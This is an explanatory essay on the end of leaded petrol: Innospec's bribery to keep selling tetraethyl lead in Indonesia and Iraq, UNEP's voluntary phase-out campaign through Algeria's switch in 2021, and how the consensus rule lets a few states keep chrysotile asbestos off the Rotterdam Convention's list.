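Under the United Nations Oil for Food programme, Iraq could sell oil despite sanctions and spend the proceeds on essential goods. From 2000 its ministries told suppliers to pay back 10 per cent of each contract. Alcor raised its prices by 10 per cent to cover this, so the kickbacks came out of funds meant to supply ordinary Iraqis. It paid $1.9 million in kickbacks on three contracts. The 2003 invasion prevented Iraqi officials from collecting on two more, and Alcor kept the extra 10 per cent.

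The bribes continued under the next Iraqi government. In October 2005 the company's agent, Ousama Naaman, warned managers that without them "our business will stop and we will lose the market". A year later managers approved the first of two payments totalling $155,000 to make sure a trial of MMT failed. MMT is a manganese compound that also raises octane, and Innospec feared Iraq would buy it instead of TEL.

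### Penalties smaller than the profits

Innospec agreed to pay $40.2 million, about two thirds of its profit on the corrupt contracts. A second complaint by the SEC (2010), against Naaman and the business director David Turner, records that the company had agreed to give up the whole $60.1 million profit but that the SEC waived all except $11.2 million. The British share was a fine of $12.7 million. Prosecutors in London had first suggested that Britain receive half the total, because managers ran the scheme from there, but the Americans refused (FCPA Professor, 2010). Lord Justice Thomas, who sentenced the British subsidiary, called its fine "wholly inadequate". He imposed it anyway because he did not want to bankrupt the company and harm employees who had done nothing wrong.

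Courts later convicted the people involved. The Serious Fraud Office's *Innospec Ltd*, a summary of the British case, lists most of the sentences. Dennis Kerrison, the chief executive until 2005 and a signatory of the "endgame" report, was sentenced in 2014 to four years in prison, which the Court of Appeal reduced to three. His successor, Paul Jennings, received two years, and Miltiades Papachristos, a scientist in the TEL business, received 18 months. Turner gave evidence for the prosecution and received a suspended sentence. An American court sent Naaman to prison for 30 months, according to the Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse's *Enforcement Action Dataset*. In 2015 Indonesian courts jailed Suroso Atmomartoyo, a former Pertamina director, for five years and the former owner of the agent's firm for three.

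### How much longer leaded petrol lasted because of the bribes

Judge Goymer, who sentenced the four executives in 2014, thought the scheme had worked in Indonesia. He called the delay in introducing unleaded fuel "a direct consequence" of the company's actions (quoted in Vitou and Kovalevsky's *Supersize me*, 2014), but the dates only partly support this.

The earliest payment that investigators could date came after Indonesia had missed its 1999 target. Bribes may have started earlier, but Peeples (2014) quotes an internal company note that the switch did not happen "for a number of reasons". The agent's campaign against the January 2005 deadline is the clearest attempt to keep lead in Indonesian petrol. The SEC says the country converted during 2005, and The Jakarta Post says 2006, so the campaign gained the company two years at most. It may have gained much less, because the January 2005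 order was under a tenth of what Indonesia had bought in 2000.

Some of the bribes were meant to keep out competing suppliers and had little to do with unleaded fuel. The document Movanet quotes describes payments to protect Octel's market share, and requests for money to pay off a rival agent who was offering Pertamina TEL from China. These bribes determined who sold Indonesia its TEL, but the country might have used just as much without them. Paying an energy official by the tonne, however, gave him a personal reason to delay the switch to unleaded petrol for as long as he could.

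The main alternative explanation for the delay is that Indonesia's refineries were not ready to make petrol without lead. Goymer accepted that no country can change over at once, but thought the company had used this as an excuse. How long bribery delayed the change depends on when the refineries could first have managed without lead. Prosecutors did not need to establish that date, because paying the bribes was itself a crime. Bribery seems likely to have caused a delay of some months to a few years, but the evidence does not support blaming it for all six or seven years between the original target and the end of sales.

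The case that bribery delayed the end of leaded petrol is weaker in Iraq. Iraq did not adopt MMT after the 2006 trial, and Naaman boasted that he had made the trial fail "against all odds". But the SEC found that he had kept some or all of the bribe for himself, so the trial may have failed without it. Iraq was also still using leaded petrol in 2016, long after the bribes had been exposed. Something else was keeping it on lead, most likely the cost of rebuilding refineries in a country at war.

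### Other suppliers, and the end of sales for cars

In 2010 the U.S. Department of Justice described Innospec as the world's only maker of TEL. That can't have been true throughout the period of the bribes, because Pertamina was offered Chinese TEL. North Korea and Myanmar reportedly bought theirs from China, while Algeria, Iraq and Yemen bought from Innospec. How much China produced is unclear.

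If Britain had closed the Ellesmere Port factory around 2003, it would have cut off most of the supply of the lead additive and probably pushed up the price, and some refineries would have converted sooner. But this might not have ended leaded petrol worldwide. Other refineries would have turned to China, and new producers might have entered a market where the gross margin was over 50 per cent. Britain banned the fuel at home but let the factory go on exporting.

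Innospec left the market when little money remained in it. Its octane business made an operating loss of $0.7 million in 2019, and the company stopped making TEL for cars on 30 June 2020. Algeria stopped selling leaded petrol 13 months later.

### Leaded fuel for small aircraft

Innospec continued to make TEL for aviation petrol, which small planes with piston engines burn. Airliners use jet fuel, which contains no lead. Many piston engines need fuel with a very high octane rating, and the usual one, called 100LL for "low lead", may contain up to 2.1 grams of lead per US gallon, about as much as ordinary American car petrol contained in 1973. But the United States used only about 180 million gallons of aviation petrol in 2024, which could have contained at most about 380 tonnes of lead, roughly 0.2 per cent of the yearly amount in car petrol at that time.

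Innospec said in its annual report for 2020 (excerpted in O'Brien, *TEL-related extracts from Innospec Quarterly Report*) that it believed it was the only producer of TEL for aviation. It expected someone to find a replacement eventually but said none was available yet, and it warned investors that a ban would reduce its profits.

In 2022 the US Federal Aviation Administration approved an unleaded fuel called G100UL for use across the piston-engine fleet, and in 2024 it approved another, 100R, for some Cessna 172s. Neither had displaced 100LL, because a new fuel also needs refiners to make it, airports to stock it, and engine makers and owners to trust it.

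American law sets no firm date for ending leaded aviation fuel nationwide, but the regulator and the industry aim to phase it out by the end of 2030. A 2024 federal law requires airports that sold it in 2022 to keep selling it until then, unless they can offer an unleaded fuel that nearly all piston aircraft may use. In the European Union, refiners have needed special authorisation to blend TEL into fuel since 1 May 2025, though those that applied in time may continue while their applications are pending.

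Innospec has applied for a permit to install two gas engines and two steam boilers at the Ellesmere Port lead plant (*Variation Application*). The equipment may also serve other parts of the site, but the application doesn't suggest that the company expects to close the plant soon.

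## The United Nations campaign and the last countries to sell leaded petrol, 2002 to 2021

In 2002, when Octel's TEL business was still very profitable, 117 countries used leaded petrol, according to UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021). Most of them were poor, and they burned a small share of the world's fuel. The World Bank had estimated a year earlier that over 80 per cent of the petrol sold worldwide was already lead-free. In September 2002 UNEP joined governments, oil companies and campaign groups in founding the Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles to end leaded petrol everywhere. This took 19 years, including more than ten for the last six countries, although nearly all of sub-Saharan Africa switched in little more than three.

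### A partnership in place of a treaty

The founders announced the partnership at the World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, where more than 200 other voluntary partnerships were also announced. The American government favoured voluntary partnerships because binding agreements take years to negotiate and countries may not carry them out. *Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles* (2011), a consultant-written EPA evaluation of the lead campaign, reports that critics thought such partnerships let governments avoid responsibility.

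Any government, industry body, campaign group or university that supported the partnership's aims could join for free. Members decided by consensus, and joining did not oblige them to do anything. A UNEP office in Nairobi ran the campaign and distributed the money in small contracts, often of $35,000 or less, to keep paperwork down. By late 2011 the lead campaign had cost about $6 million, roughly what Innospec had paid in bribes to sell TEL. That figure excludes what refineries spent on new equipment and what partners spent on their own staff and travel.

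Oil companies had reasons to take part. Frank Sprow, a vice-president of ExxonMobil, told African officials in 2001 that his industry wanted leaded petrol phased out everywhere. ExxonMobil sold fuel and lubricants in about 45 African countries but was a partner in refineries in only four south of the Sahara, and it had already given up lead in its largest markets. Carmakers wanted unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters, while Innospec, which had a lot to lose, never joined.

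### How sub-Saharan Africa switched

The African campaign began before the partnership existed. In June 2001 almost 200 people from 25 countries met in Dakar, Senegal, at a conference organised by the World Bank. Petrol in most of the region then contained 0.8 grams of lead per litre, twice West Germany's 1972 limit. Of the region's 49 countries, only Sudan was free of leaded petrol, because it had never added lead and sold low-octane fuel instead. The participants agreed to end the use of leaded petrol by 2005, and recommended that governments cut the average lead content to 0.4 grams per litre by 2002 and 0.2 by 2003. The Declaration of Dakar was not binding, and the World Bank expected the hard part to be getting governments to accept the plans.

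Many officials did not know that lead was harming people in their own cities. At regional workshops, the partnership presented results from countries that had already switched. In Bangkok, for example, average blood lead among traffic police fell from 281 micrograms per litre in 1993 to 56 in 2000. Some officials found foreign evidence unconvincing and asked for local figures, so UNEP paid for blood tests in Ghana and Kenya. A quarter of the Kenyans tested had more than 100 micrograms per litre, the level at which WHO called for action, and most of them lived in Nairobi. Ghana's environment minister later said that such tests had made his country more determined to switch.

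In most countries the biggest obstacle was the fear that unleaded petrol would ruin old cars. An engine's exhaust valves close against metal rings called valve seats. Lead leaves a coating that protects the seats, and without it soft ones can wear away. The partnership set up a working group on the problem, which reported in 2004. American regulators had concluded in the 1980s that engines built for leaded petrol needed a little lead to avoid damage, so UNEP goes too far when it calls the danger an "urban legend". Quartz reports more cautiously that lead helps only very old cars driven in extreme conditions. Few African drivers would have noticed a difference with unleaded petrol.

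How quickly a country could switch depended mainly on whether it refined its own petrol. A country that imported all its petrol could order unleaded petrol and flush its storage tanks, and EPA reports that some did this in a few weeks. Unleaded petrol was also becoming cheaper and easier to buy as more countries adopted it. A country with a refinery had to find another source of octane. Modern refineries had several ways to do this, but older, simpler ones had few and often needed new equipment. UNEP encouraged importers to buy on the world market if nearby refineries would not make unleaded petrol, which put those refineries at risk of losing customers. Oil industry engineers also worked out solutions for individual refineries.

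A few refineries and ports supplied most of the region, so one country's switch to unleaded petrol often led its neighbours to switch too. The Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles' *Sub-Saharan Africa Lead Matrix* (2009), a country-by-country record, shows several groups of countries linked in this way.

| Supplier | Supplier's switch | Countries that depended on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cameroon | July 2004 | Central African Republic, Chad |
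| Benin | December 2004 | Niger |
| Gabon | October 2005 | Equatorial Guinea |
| Kenya | December 2005 | Rwanda, Burundi |
| South Africa | January 2006 | Botswana, Lesotho, Namibia, Swaziland |

Some of these countries had a second supplier. Chad also bought from Nigeria, and Burundi from Tanzania.

UNEP announced that the whole region would be unleaded from 1 January 2006. This was nearly true, but Malawi set its date for February 2006, and Zambia did not finish until March 2007. In February 2009 the partnership still recorded that it had no information on Guinea-Bissau and Sierra Leone, and that they would probably switch once West African refineries did. Even so, most of a very poor region gave up leaded petrol within five years of the Dakar meeting.

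The partnership's contribution to this is less certain. In a 2010 evaluation for UNEP, the consultants David and Hazel Todd estimated that the switch would have taken at least ten years without the partnership, instead of five. They based this on how little had happened before 2001. But the Dakar meeting took place more than a year before the partnership began, and importers would have had a growing reason to switch anyway as unleaded petrol became cheaper. EPA's consultants can't settle the question, because they assumed from the start that the campaign had worked and interviewed people who had been involved in it. Some of those people said their countries would still be using leaded petrol without it. The campaign as a whole, including the World Bank's part, probably saved several years.

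### One to three cents a litre

Studies from the 1990s estimated that replacing lead cost one to three US cents per litre of petrol. By 2011, the EPA's estimate ranged from less than a tenth of a cent to two cents, so filling a 40-litre tank would cost at most 80 cents more. Thailand's switch to unleaded petrol cost about $8 million, and researchers valued the health benefits at $280 million.

Replacing lead is cheap because refiners add it on purpose and can stop. Sulphur, which the partnership tackled next, is already in crude oil, and refineries need much more expensive equipment to remove it. But the cost per litre of replacing lead is averaged over many years of sales, and the owner of an old refinery has to pay for new equipment before selling any unleaded petrol. In a poor country the owner may be the government, which has many other uses for the money.

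### The last six countries

In 2005 the partnership set 2008 as the target for ending leaded petrol worldwide. Its members knew that some countries would miss the date but hoped that setting one would hurry the others. At meetings, UNEP staff showed maps with countries still using leaded petrol in red and those that had stopped in blue, and a few officials told EPA's evaluators that they had acted partly to avoid embarrassment. One said his country had not wanted to be the last in its region.

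Thirteen countries were left in 2009. Their problems differed, according to the partnership's plans for them, which EPA published without naming the countries. One needed money to upgrade a refinery. In another, UNEP could not hold a workshop until the security situation improved. A third country had already stopped selling leaded petrol and only needed a law banning it.

In January 2011 six countries still sold leaded petrol. The Partnership for Clean Fuels and Vehicles' *Global Elimination of Leaded Petrol* (2011) lists Afghanistan, North Korea and Myanmar as selling only leaded petrol, and Iraq, Algeria and Yemen as selling both leaded and unleaded. The partnership expected all six to finish by 2013, and Innospec expected to stop selling TEL for cars in 2012. Both forecasts were about eight years too early, and all six countries were still on the list in 2014.

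War and isolation explain much of the delay. At least three of the six countries were in severe political turmoil in 2011, and the partnership had to cancel workshops or could not enter the country. Jane Akumu, who worked on the campaign at UNEP, told Quartz that politics had made these governments hard to lobby. Campaigners asked them to acknowledge the danger to health, tax unleaded petrol less than leaded and ban leaded imports. UNEP says North Korean officials were eager to switch, despite what the country's reputation might suggest.

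North Korea, Myanmar and Afghanistan had stopped selling leaded petrol by 2016. Iraq and Yemen followed, according to DW's *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol* (2021), and by 2020 only Algeria was left. More exact dates are hard to establish. Our World in Data's *Global phase-out of leaded petrol in road vehicles* (2021) lists the years in which countries banned it, but some are missing.

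### Why Algeria was last

Algeria produces a lot of oil, and by 2020 it was neither at war nor isolated. But its refineries, owned by the state oil company Sonatrach, made leaded premium petrol and not enough unleaded petrol. In 2019 Algerians used 3.9 million tonnes of petrol, of which 578,000 tonnes, about 15 per cent, was imported unleaded, according to energy ministry figures in Dzair Tube's *Stations services : suppression de l'essence super avec plomb à compter de 2021* (2020). An earlier ban on leaded petrol would have forced the government to import more or leave drivers short of fuel, and would have left Sonatrach with petrol it could not sell at home.

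In September 2020 the ministry announced that service stations would stop selling leaded premium the following year. The refineries would turn most of it into unleaded petrol, and Algeria could then stop importing. The Maghreb Times (2021) reported that by June 2021 the head of the fuel regulator put Sonatrach's capacity for unleaded petrol at more than 4 million tonnes a year, against demand of 3.74 million. The energy minister promised that unleaded petrol would still cost 45 dinars a litre.

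Sonatrach stopped making leaded petrol, and Algeria spent ten months cleaning lead residue out of tanks and distribution networks. The minister set 1 July 2021 as the end of sales, and the last stocks ran out that month.

The campaigners treat Algeria's decision as the result of long persuasion, but its TEL supplier, Innospec, may have mattered too. Innospec had stopped making TEL for cars less than three months before the ministry's announcement. Algeria may have given up leaded petrol because its supplier was leaving the market, or Innospec may have closed the business because it knew its last customer was about to stop buying. Either way, Algeria had by then built the refining capacity to manage without lead, which it had lacked when the campaign began pressing it.

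### Where the figure of 1.2 million deaths comes from

In August 2021, UNEP announced that ending leaded petrol was preventing 1.2 million premature deaths and saving $2.45 trillion each year. UNEP's *The Fuels Campaign* attributes both figures to a study that UNEP commissioned. Peter Tsai and Thomas Hatfield, of California State University, Northridge, published it in 2011 as *Global Benefits From the Phaseout of Leaded Fuel*.

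Tsai and Hatfield did not measure lead or count deaths country by country. In a summary reprinted by EPA, they explain that they reviewed earlier research, most of it American, and selected what they considered the most accurate estimates. The benefits included better health, higher earnings for people who had not lost IQ points to lead as children, and less crime. They then scaled the American benefit up to the whole world by economic output:

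world benefit = US benefit × (world GDP ÷ US GDP)

Their best estimate in 2010 was $2.44 trillion a year, or about 4 per cent of world GDP, with a range of $1.74 trillion to $2.83 trillion. The other estimates they reviewed ran from $1 trillion to $6 trillion.

The formula applies the same damage per dollar of output to every country and leaves out how much lead a country's petrol contained, how many cars it had and how close people lived to traffic. Poor countries therefore account for little of the total, however badly lead affected them. Africa's share was $92 billion, less than 4 per cent, according to LEAD Action News' *Urgent need to cut the leaded petrol supply chain* (2011).

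UNEP's announcement can also lead readers to give its campaign too much credit. The estimate of 1.2 million deaths prevented covers the worldwide move away from leaded petrol, including in the United States, Japan and western Europe, which had finished or nearly finished before 2002. The partnership helped prevent only part of that total, and Algeria's switch in 2021 prevented a tiny fraction of it.

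Some of the details are unreliable. Tsai and Hatfield's summary puts the yearly saving at over 300,000 IQ points, while EPA's account of the same study puts it at 322 million, so one figure is presumably a slip. UNEP reports that the change prevents 58 million crimes a year, but a partnership leaflet changed this to 58 million fewer men in prison. EPA explicitly declined to endorse the study's findings.

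Hatfield himself at first thought the early results looked "too good to be true", according to 環境資訊中心's *聯合國十年有成 含鉛汽油即將走入歷史*, a Taiwanese environmental news report. He kept the results because he found other research that supported the method and because leading experts had reviewed the work.

Later research doesn't settle whether the total is too high or too low. A study described by Medical Xpress (2023) found that removing lead from American petrol was still worth just over 1 per cent of national income a year, or about $252 billion in 2020. That is far below 4 per cent, but it counts only higher earnings, not early deaths or crime. Larsen and Sánchez-Triana (2023), in *Global health burden and cost of lead exposure in children and adults*, estimate that lead from all sources killed 5.5 million adults through heart disease in 2019, six times the figure for that year from the Global Burden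 of Disease, a large international study. Given a sixfold difference over one cause of death in one year, 1.2 million is a rough guide at best.

The case for ending leaded petrol would hold even if the true benefit were only a tenth of the estimate, or $245 billion a year. At two cents a litre, that would pay for replacing the lead in about 12 trillion litres of petrol, many times what the world burns in a year.

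### How anyone knows that sales have ended

The partnership relied mostly on formal letters that governments sent UNEP when their countries switched. The partners decided against official inspections and penalties for false claims because they thought these would damage trust and discourage governments from joining. They did compare the letters with a commercial database of fuel quality, and they tested some fuel and blood samples. According to EPA, these tests were too few to show how much lead any one country's petrol contained. In their 2010 evaluation, the Todds recommended that future partnerships monitor compliance and consider sanctions.

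Algeria's government confirmed in July 2021 that service stations no longer sold leaded petrol. The Climate and Clean Air Coalition's *Promoting Cleaner Fuels and Vehicles Worldwide* (2025) still describes the elimination as complete. There seems to be no public report of leaded road fuel on sale since 2021, nor any worldwide testing programme that would detect it. Small illegal sales are possible, and the partnership had trouble with illegal trade in TEL before 2011. A large-scale return is unlikely because a refinery would have to find a new supplier of TEL for car fuel, and the fuel would ruin the catalytic converters in modern cars.

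No treaty required any country to give up leaded petrol. The voluntary approach worked partly because switching was cheap and few businesses apart from the makers of TEL stood to lose much. The campaign could not compel Algeria, which took 19 years to switch. But a government that wanted to keep leaded petrol could delay only its own switch, because other countries did not need its consent.

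## The Rotterdam Convention: how a few states keep chrysotile off the list

No worldwide treaty required countries to give up leaded petrol, and none requires them to give up chrysotile. The Rotterdam Convention, adopted in 1998 and in force since 2004, could make exporters respect an importing country's decision about chrysotile, but only if chrysotile is added to Annex III, its list of hazardous chemicals. The convention had 167 parties in 2025, nearly all of them states, and any one of them can block an addition. In 2006 they agreed that chrysotile meets every criterion for listing, but at ten conferences from 2006 to 2025 a few of them objected to adding it, and it is still not on the list.

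### From a national ban to Annex III

The listing process begins when a government bans or severely restricts a chemical at home, which it is supposed to report to the treaty's secretariat within 90 days. These notifications go to the Chemical Review Committee, a group of experts whom governments appoint. According to *Summary report, 28 April* (2025) by Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a service that covers UN environmental talks, the committee checks them against the treaty's criteria. If notifications from two of the treaty's regions pass, the committee drafts a guidance document about the chemical and recommends it for Annex III.

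In the draft report of the 2025 conference (Rotterdam Convention, 2025), a delegate speaking for a group of countries explains that the committee's test is whether the notifications for a chemical meet the criteria. One criterion is that deliberate misuse alone is not a good enough reason to list a chemical. The committee does not have to fully assess for itself how dangerous the chemical is.

The recommendation then goes to the conference of all the parties, which decides by consensus. The conference adopts a proposal if no party objects, even if some delegations say nothing.

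Governments meant listings to require consensus, as Japan reminded the conference in 2008, and changing that would mean amending the treaty. They have not agreed to vote on other substantive matters either. The draft rules of procedure would allow a two-thirds vote when consensus fails, but this passage is still in square brackets, which mark disputed text. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–13 October 2006* (2006) records the conference president's ruling that all decisions would need consensus until the brackets were removed. The conference postponed the question yet again in 2025.

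### What a listing would change

If the conference listed chrysotile, every government would receive the guidance document and have to tell the secretariat whether it allowed imports. The secretariat would publish the answers, and exporting governments would have to make sure their companies complied with them. According to a news report republished by IPEN, a network of campaign groups, exporters must ensure the destination country knows the risks and has explicitly agreed to the import. Exporters would also have to label the product as hazardous.

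Listing chrysotile would not ban it, so Russia could keep mining it and any country that wanted it could keep buying it. TEL shows how little a listing can do by itself. Governments added TEL to the consent procedure in September 2004, at the same session where they failed to agree on chrysotile, and Innospec kept selling TEL for cars for almost 16 years afterwards.

The procedure also depends on importing governments submitting their decisions. In 2006 many had not done so for the 39 chemicals then listed, and in 2025 the European Union was still asking for missing decisions.

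Governments had added four other types of asbestos to the procedure in 2003. But chrysotile made up about 94 per cent of the asbestos used worldwide in 2006, so these controls covered only a small part of the trade.

### Ten conferences and their objectors

Canada led the opposition in 2006. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 10 October 2006* (2006), it argued that the conference's role was to make policy decisions, and it opposed listing "at this time". Ukraine, Kyrgyzstan, Iran, Peru, India and Russia supported Canada. New Zealand suggested listing chrysotile at once but delaying the listing's effect until the objectors' concerns had been met, but this proposal also failed. After a long debate, the conference did agree that the committee had followed the correct procedure and that chrysotile met the criteria.

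On 21 June 2011, five parties spoke against listing chrysotile while Canada stayed silent, according to *Canada, A Pariah State*, an account by the campaign group International Ban Asbestos Secretariat. The next day India, one of the five, dropped its objection, and campaigners hoped the other four would follow. By the end of the week, a UN spokesman had named Canada among the countries that blocked the listing (Insurance Journal, 2011). Canada later changed sides, for reasons tied to its history as an exporter.

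Conference reporters, newspapers, campaigners and the chrysotile industry's supporters have published lists of objectors that don't always match. *Summary report, 27–31 October 2008* (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2008) names six, and Dutta (2008), a campaigner who attended the informal talks, adds India. *Alarm as some nations block move on asbestos* (The Irish Times) names seven for 2013. Hindry's *A Pyrrhic victory for the Russian asbestos industry* counts seven in the 2015 debate but only four at the final session.

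Hazards' *Surviving asbestos* (2017) names seven countries that opposed listing chrysotile in 2017, while Chemistry World's *Chrysotile will not be added to Rotterdam Convention’s list of hazardous substances* names six, leaving out Belarus. The 2025 conference welcomed Belarus as a new party, so it could not have blocked the listing in 2017. Russia had not ratified the treaty in 2008 either. The table therefore shows which countries spoke against listing, and not all of them had the power to stop it.

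The longest list of opposing countries is for 2019 and comes from the winning side. In *Rotterdam Convention Meeting Concludes in Favour of Chrysotile Asbestos* (2019), the International Alliance of Trade Union Organizations "Chrysotile" credits ten countries with blocking the listing. The names for 2023 come from the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UN Convention Defiled*, and those for 2025 come from *BRS Conventions COPs Highlights* (Allan, Dubrova and colleagues, 2025), a daily record of the talks.

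| Year | States that spoke against listing | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Canada, India, Iran, Kyrgyzstan, Peru, Russia, Ukraine | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |
| 2008 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe; India in informal talks | Earth Negotiations Bulletin; Dutta |
| 2011 | Canada, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Ukraine, Vietnam; India until it changed its mind | Insurance Journal; International Ban Asbestos Secretariat |
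| 2013 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Ukraine, Vietnam, Zimbabwe | The Irish Times |
| 2015 | Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Zimbabwe; Cuba, India and Pakistan in the debate only | Hindry |
| 2017 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Russia, Syria, Zimbabwe; Belarus in one account | Chemistry World; Hazards |
| 2019 | Cuba, India, Iran, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Syria, Venezuela, Zimbabwe | International Alliance of Trade Union Organizations “Chrysotile” |
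| 2022 | No consensus; objectors not named | Earth Negotiations Bulletin |
| 2023 | India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Pakistan, Russia, Zimbabwe | International Ban Asbestos Secretariat |
| 2025 | Belarus, India, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Russia | Allan and colleagues |

The table names sixteen objecting states, but never more than ten in one year. Kyrgyzstan appears in every year for which names were recorded, and Kazakhstan in every such year since 2008. Others objected only in some years. Peru opposed listing in 2006 but was asking for it by 2008. Venezuela supported listing in 2008, opposed it in 2019 and was no longer among the objectors in 2023. Iran spoke in favour of listing in 2025.

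Countries that mine asbestos don't all take the same side. China and Brazil both mine it, but neither is in the table, and Brazil spoke in favour of listing chrysotile in 2025, along with 32 other countries and the European Union. Zimbabwe, a regular objector, asked only for a delay that year. The conference put chrysotile on the agenda of its next meeting, planned for Panama City from 19 to 30 April 2027.

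### The objectors' reasons and the replies

In 2006 the objectors said it was too early to decide. They wanted to wait for the full text of a WHO report that the conference had seen only in summary. Ukraine and Iran also wanted more information about substitutes, and said that the known ones were more hazardous than chrysotile. Liberia and Norway replied that a listing could encourage people to look for better substitutes.

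By 2025 some objectors had gone further. Allan and colleagues report that Russia and Kyrgyzstan told the conference there was no evidence that chrysotile does harm. Kazakhstan called the evidence for a listing insufficient, and Zimbabwe wanted to wait for new evidence. Russia also asked the secretariat to specify that the asbestos in a table of exports was amphibole, the group that includes the other commercial types, not chrysotile.

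This argument is very weak. WHO's position is that chrysotile causes cancer, as all types of asbestos do, and it has been settled since 2006 that chrysotile meets the treaty's test for listing. Supporters of listing sometimes overstate their case too. One campaign group told the 2025 conference that chrysotile causes 70 per cent of all occupational cancers, but WHO's estimate is for deaths from occupational cancer and covers every type of asbestos.

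In 2006, Canada and Kyrgyzstan made a better argument about who should decide. Kyrgyzstan, with Russia's support, complained that the conference's statement on correct procedure gave the experts' recommendation too much weight and reduced governments' powers. The treaty does leave the decision to governments, and there would be little point in asking the conference if every chemical that met the criteria had to be listed. But a government that relies on this argument still needs a reason to oppose a listing, and by 2025 the most common reason was economic.

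Laos, Belarus, India and Kyrgyzstan told the 2025 conference that chrysotile was important to their economies. An employers' group from Kazakhstan spoke of jobs in the chrysotile cement industry, and the pro-chrysotile union alliance said workers know how to handle the material safely. Supporters of listing answered, as they do for every chemical, that listing in Annex III is not a ban. In that year's pesticide debates, delegates also cited a study that found no conclusive evidence that listing affects prices or trade.

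That study covered only certain pesticides, so it can't show that listing chrysotile wouldn't hurt its exporters. A government that has to record a decision on chrysotile imports might refuse them. But anyone can already look up the dangers of asbestos. An observer quoted by Earth Negotiations Bulletin made much the same point about the whole treaty, saying that one side claims listing damages trade but can't prove it systematically, while the other says listing only spreads information, which is already on the internet.

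Failing to list chrysotile may matter more than the paperwork a listing would require. Solidar Suisse, a Swiss aid organisation, and several unions said in 2025 that the industry uses each failure to list chrysotile to argue that it is safe to use and to avoid health labels. That would explain why both sides care so much about a measure with modest legal effects.

### How one objection in 167 is enough

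Suppose that each of the 167 parties has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a listing, and that no party's choice affects any other's. Each party then has a 99 per cent chance of letting it through, but the listing passes only if all of them do:

chance of passing = 0.99^167 ≈ 0.19

The listing would fail about four times in five, although on average fewer than two parties would object. If each party's chance of objecting were 2 per cent, the listing would pass only about 3 per cent of the time. It would have an even chance of passing if each party's chance of objecting were about 0.4 per cent. A listing also becomes less likely to pass as a treaty gains parties. With the 109 parties the convention had in October 2006, a listing would have passed 33 per cent of the time if each party had a 1 per cent chance of objecting.

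Under a three-quarters voting rule, if all 167 parties voted, it would take 42 of them to block a listing. If each party had a 1 per cent chance of opposing it, that would practically never happen.

The assumption that governments decide independently is unrealistic, however. If it were true, the objectors would vary more or less at random from one conference to the next, but Kyrgyzstan objected at all nine conferences for which the objectors' names are available. A country with a 1 per cent chance of objecting each time would have a one in a billion billion chance of doing that. It is much more realistic to assume that a few governments are almost certain to object and about 150 are almost certain not to. Chrysotile's chance of being listed is then close to zero, and winning over more of the 150 would make no difference.

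Some of the objectors share an interest in selling or using chrysotile, and they appear to coordinate. The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention 2013* (2013), an activist's diary, describes a campaign led by Russia. This is an opponent's view, but the pro-chrysotile union alliance also attributed its success in 2019 to a "consolidated position" among the ten countries. Since one objection is enough to block a listing, a government that finds objecting embarrassing can leave it to another, as Canada tried to do in 2011.

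The chance of the deadlock ending also depends on how closely the objectors' decisions are linked. Suppose each of the six countries that objected in 2025 has a one in two chance of giving up before the next conference. If they decide independently, the chance that all six give up is one in 64. If five of them follow the sixth, it is one in two. The real figure is unknown, but one country's change of mind has so far achieved little. When India dropped its objection in 2011, the others kept theirs, and by 2013 India was objecting again.

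### Attempts to get round the rule

Switzerland offered the 2008 conference six ways of dealing with chemicals that met the criteria for listing but could not get consensus. The most direct was to allow votes on listing, and another was to put such chemicals in a new annex. Others were to list a chemical but delay the effect for countries that objected. The mildest was to leave it off the list and ask governments to apply the consent procedure voluntarily.

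Several governments that wanted chrysotile listed, including Norway, still defended consensus. Argentina, with Canada's support, said that voting on Annex III would create a dual system and could weaken the treaty. The United States and Russia, which had not yet ratified, said that giving up consensus might stop them from ratifying. This argument is serious because a trade treaty is less effective if large exporters stay outside it. But Russia did join, and it has objected to listing chrysotile at every conference since 2013 for which the objectors' names are available.

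The 2008 conference couldn't even agree on a voluntary procedure. South Africa, on behalf of the African countries, proposed inviting governments to consider one. Russia and Ukraine called the idea a step backwards, while Argentina, Australia and New Zealand feared that a permanent voluntary system would weaken the treaty.

A proposal to allow votes on listing failed at the 2017 conference. In October 2016, fourteen African countries, including Zimbabwe, submitted a separate amendment to the article on technical assistance. Governments were still discussing it in 2025.

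Supporters of reform came closest to changing the rules in May 2023, after the conference had listed one pesticide and failed to agree on six other chemicals. They proposed a new annex for chemicals that could not get consensus. The consent procedure would have applied to these chemicals, but only for countries that ratified the change. Amending the treaty requires a three-quarters majority when consensus fails, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that the proposal narrowly missed it.

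Even if the vote had succeeded, Russia and Kazakhstan could have declined to ratify the new annex. Importing countries that joined would have had a formal procedure and more information, but probably no new way to make the main exporters follow their decisions. The European Union already asks importing countries for explicit consent before it exports some unlisted pesticides, but that works because the EU is willing to do so, and the main chrysotile exporters are not.

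In 2025 Kazakhstan proposed that any item the conference had failed to settle at three ordinary meetings should count as concluded and come off the agenda. This would have suited the objectors, since attempts to list chrysotile had failed at nine conferences by then, but Kazakhstan withdrew the proposal after a debate. Brazil proposed a permanent committee to examine the treaty's effectiveness, including the stages before a listing. Opponents replied that the expert committee was doing its job and that the problem arose later, when a few governments blocked its recommendations. The conference agreed only to more training for the experts and more exchange of information, and it left the consensus rule unchanged.

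### Why fenthion got through

Fenthion is a pesticide that several African countries have used against quelea, a bird that destroys crops. Chad asked for a concentrated form of it to be listed through a separate route for pesticide products that prove especially hazardous in use. In 2015 the conference agreed that this form met the criteria but could not agree to list it. The conference listed it without objection on 7 May 2025, the same day that the proposal to list chrysotile failed for the tenth time. India, which spoke in favour of listing fenthion, opposed listing chrysotile.

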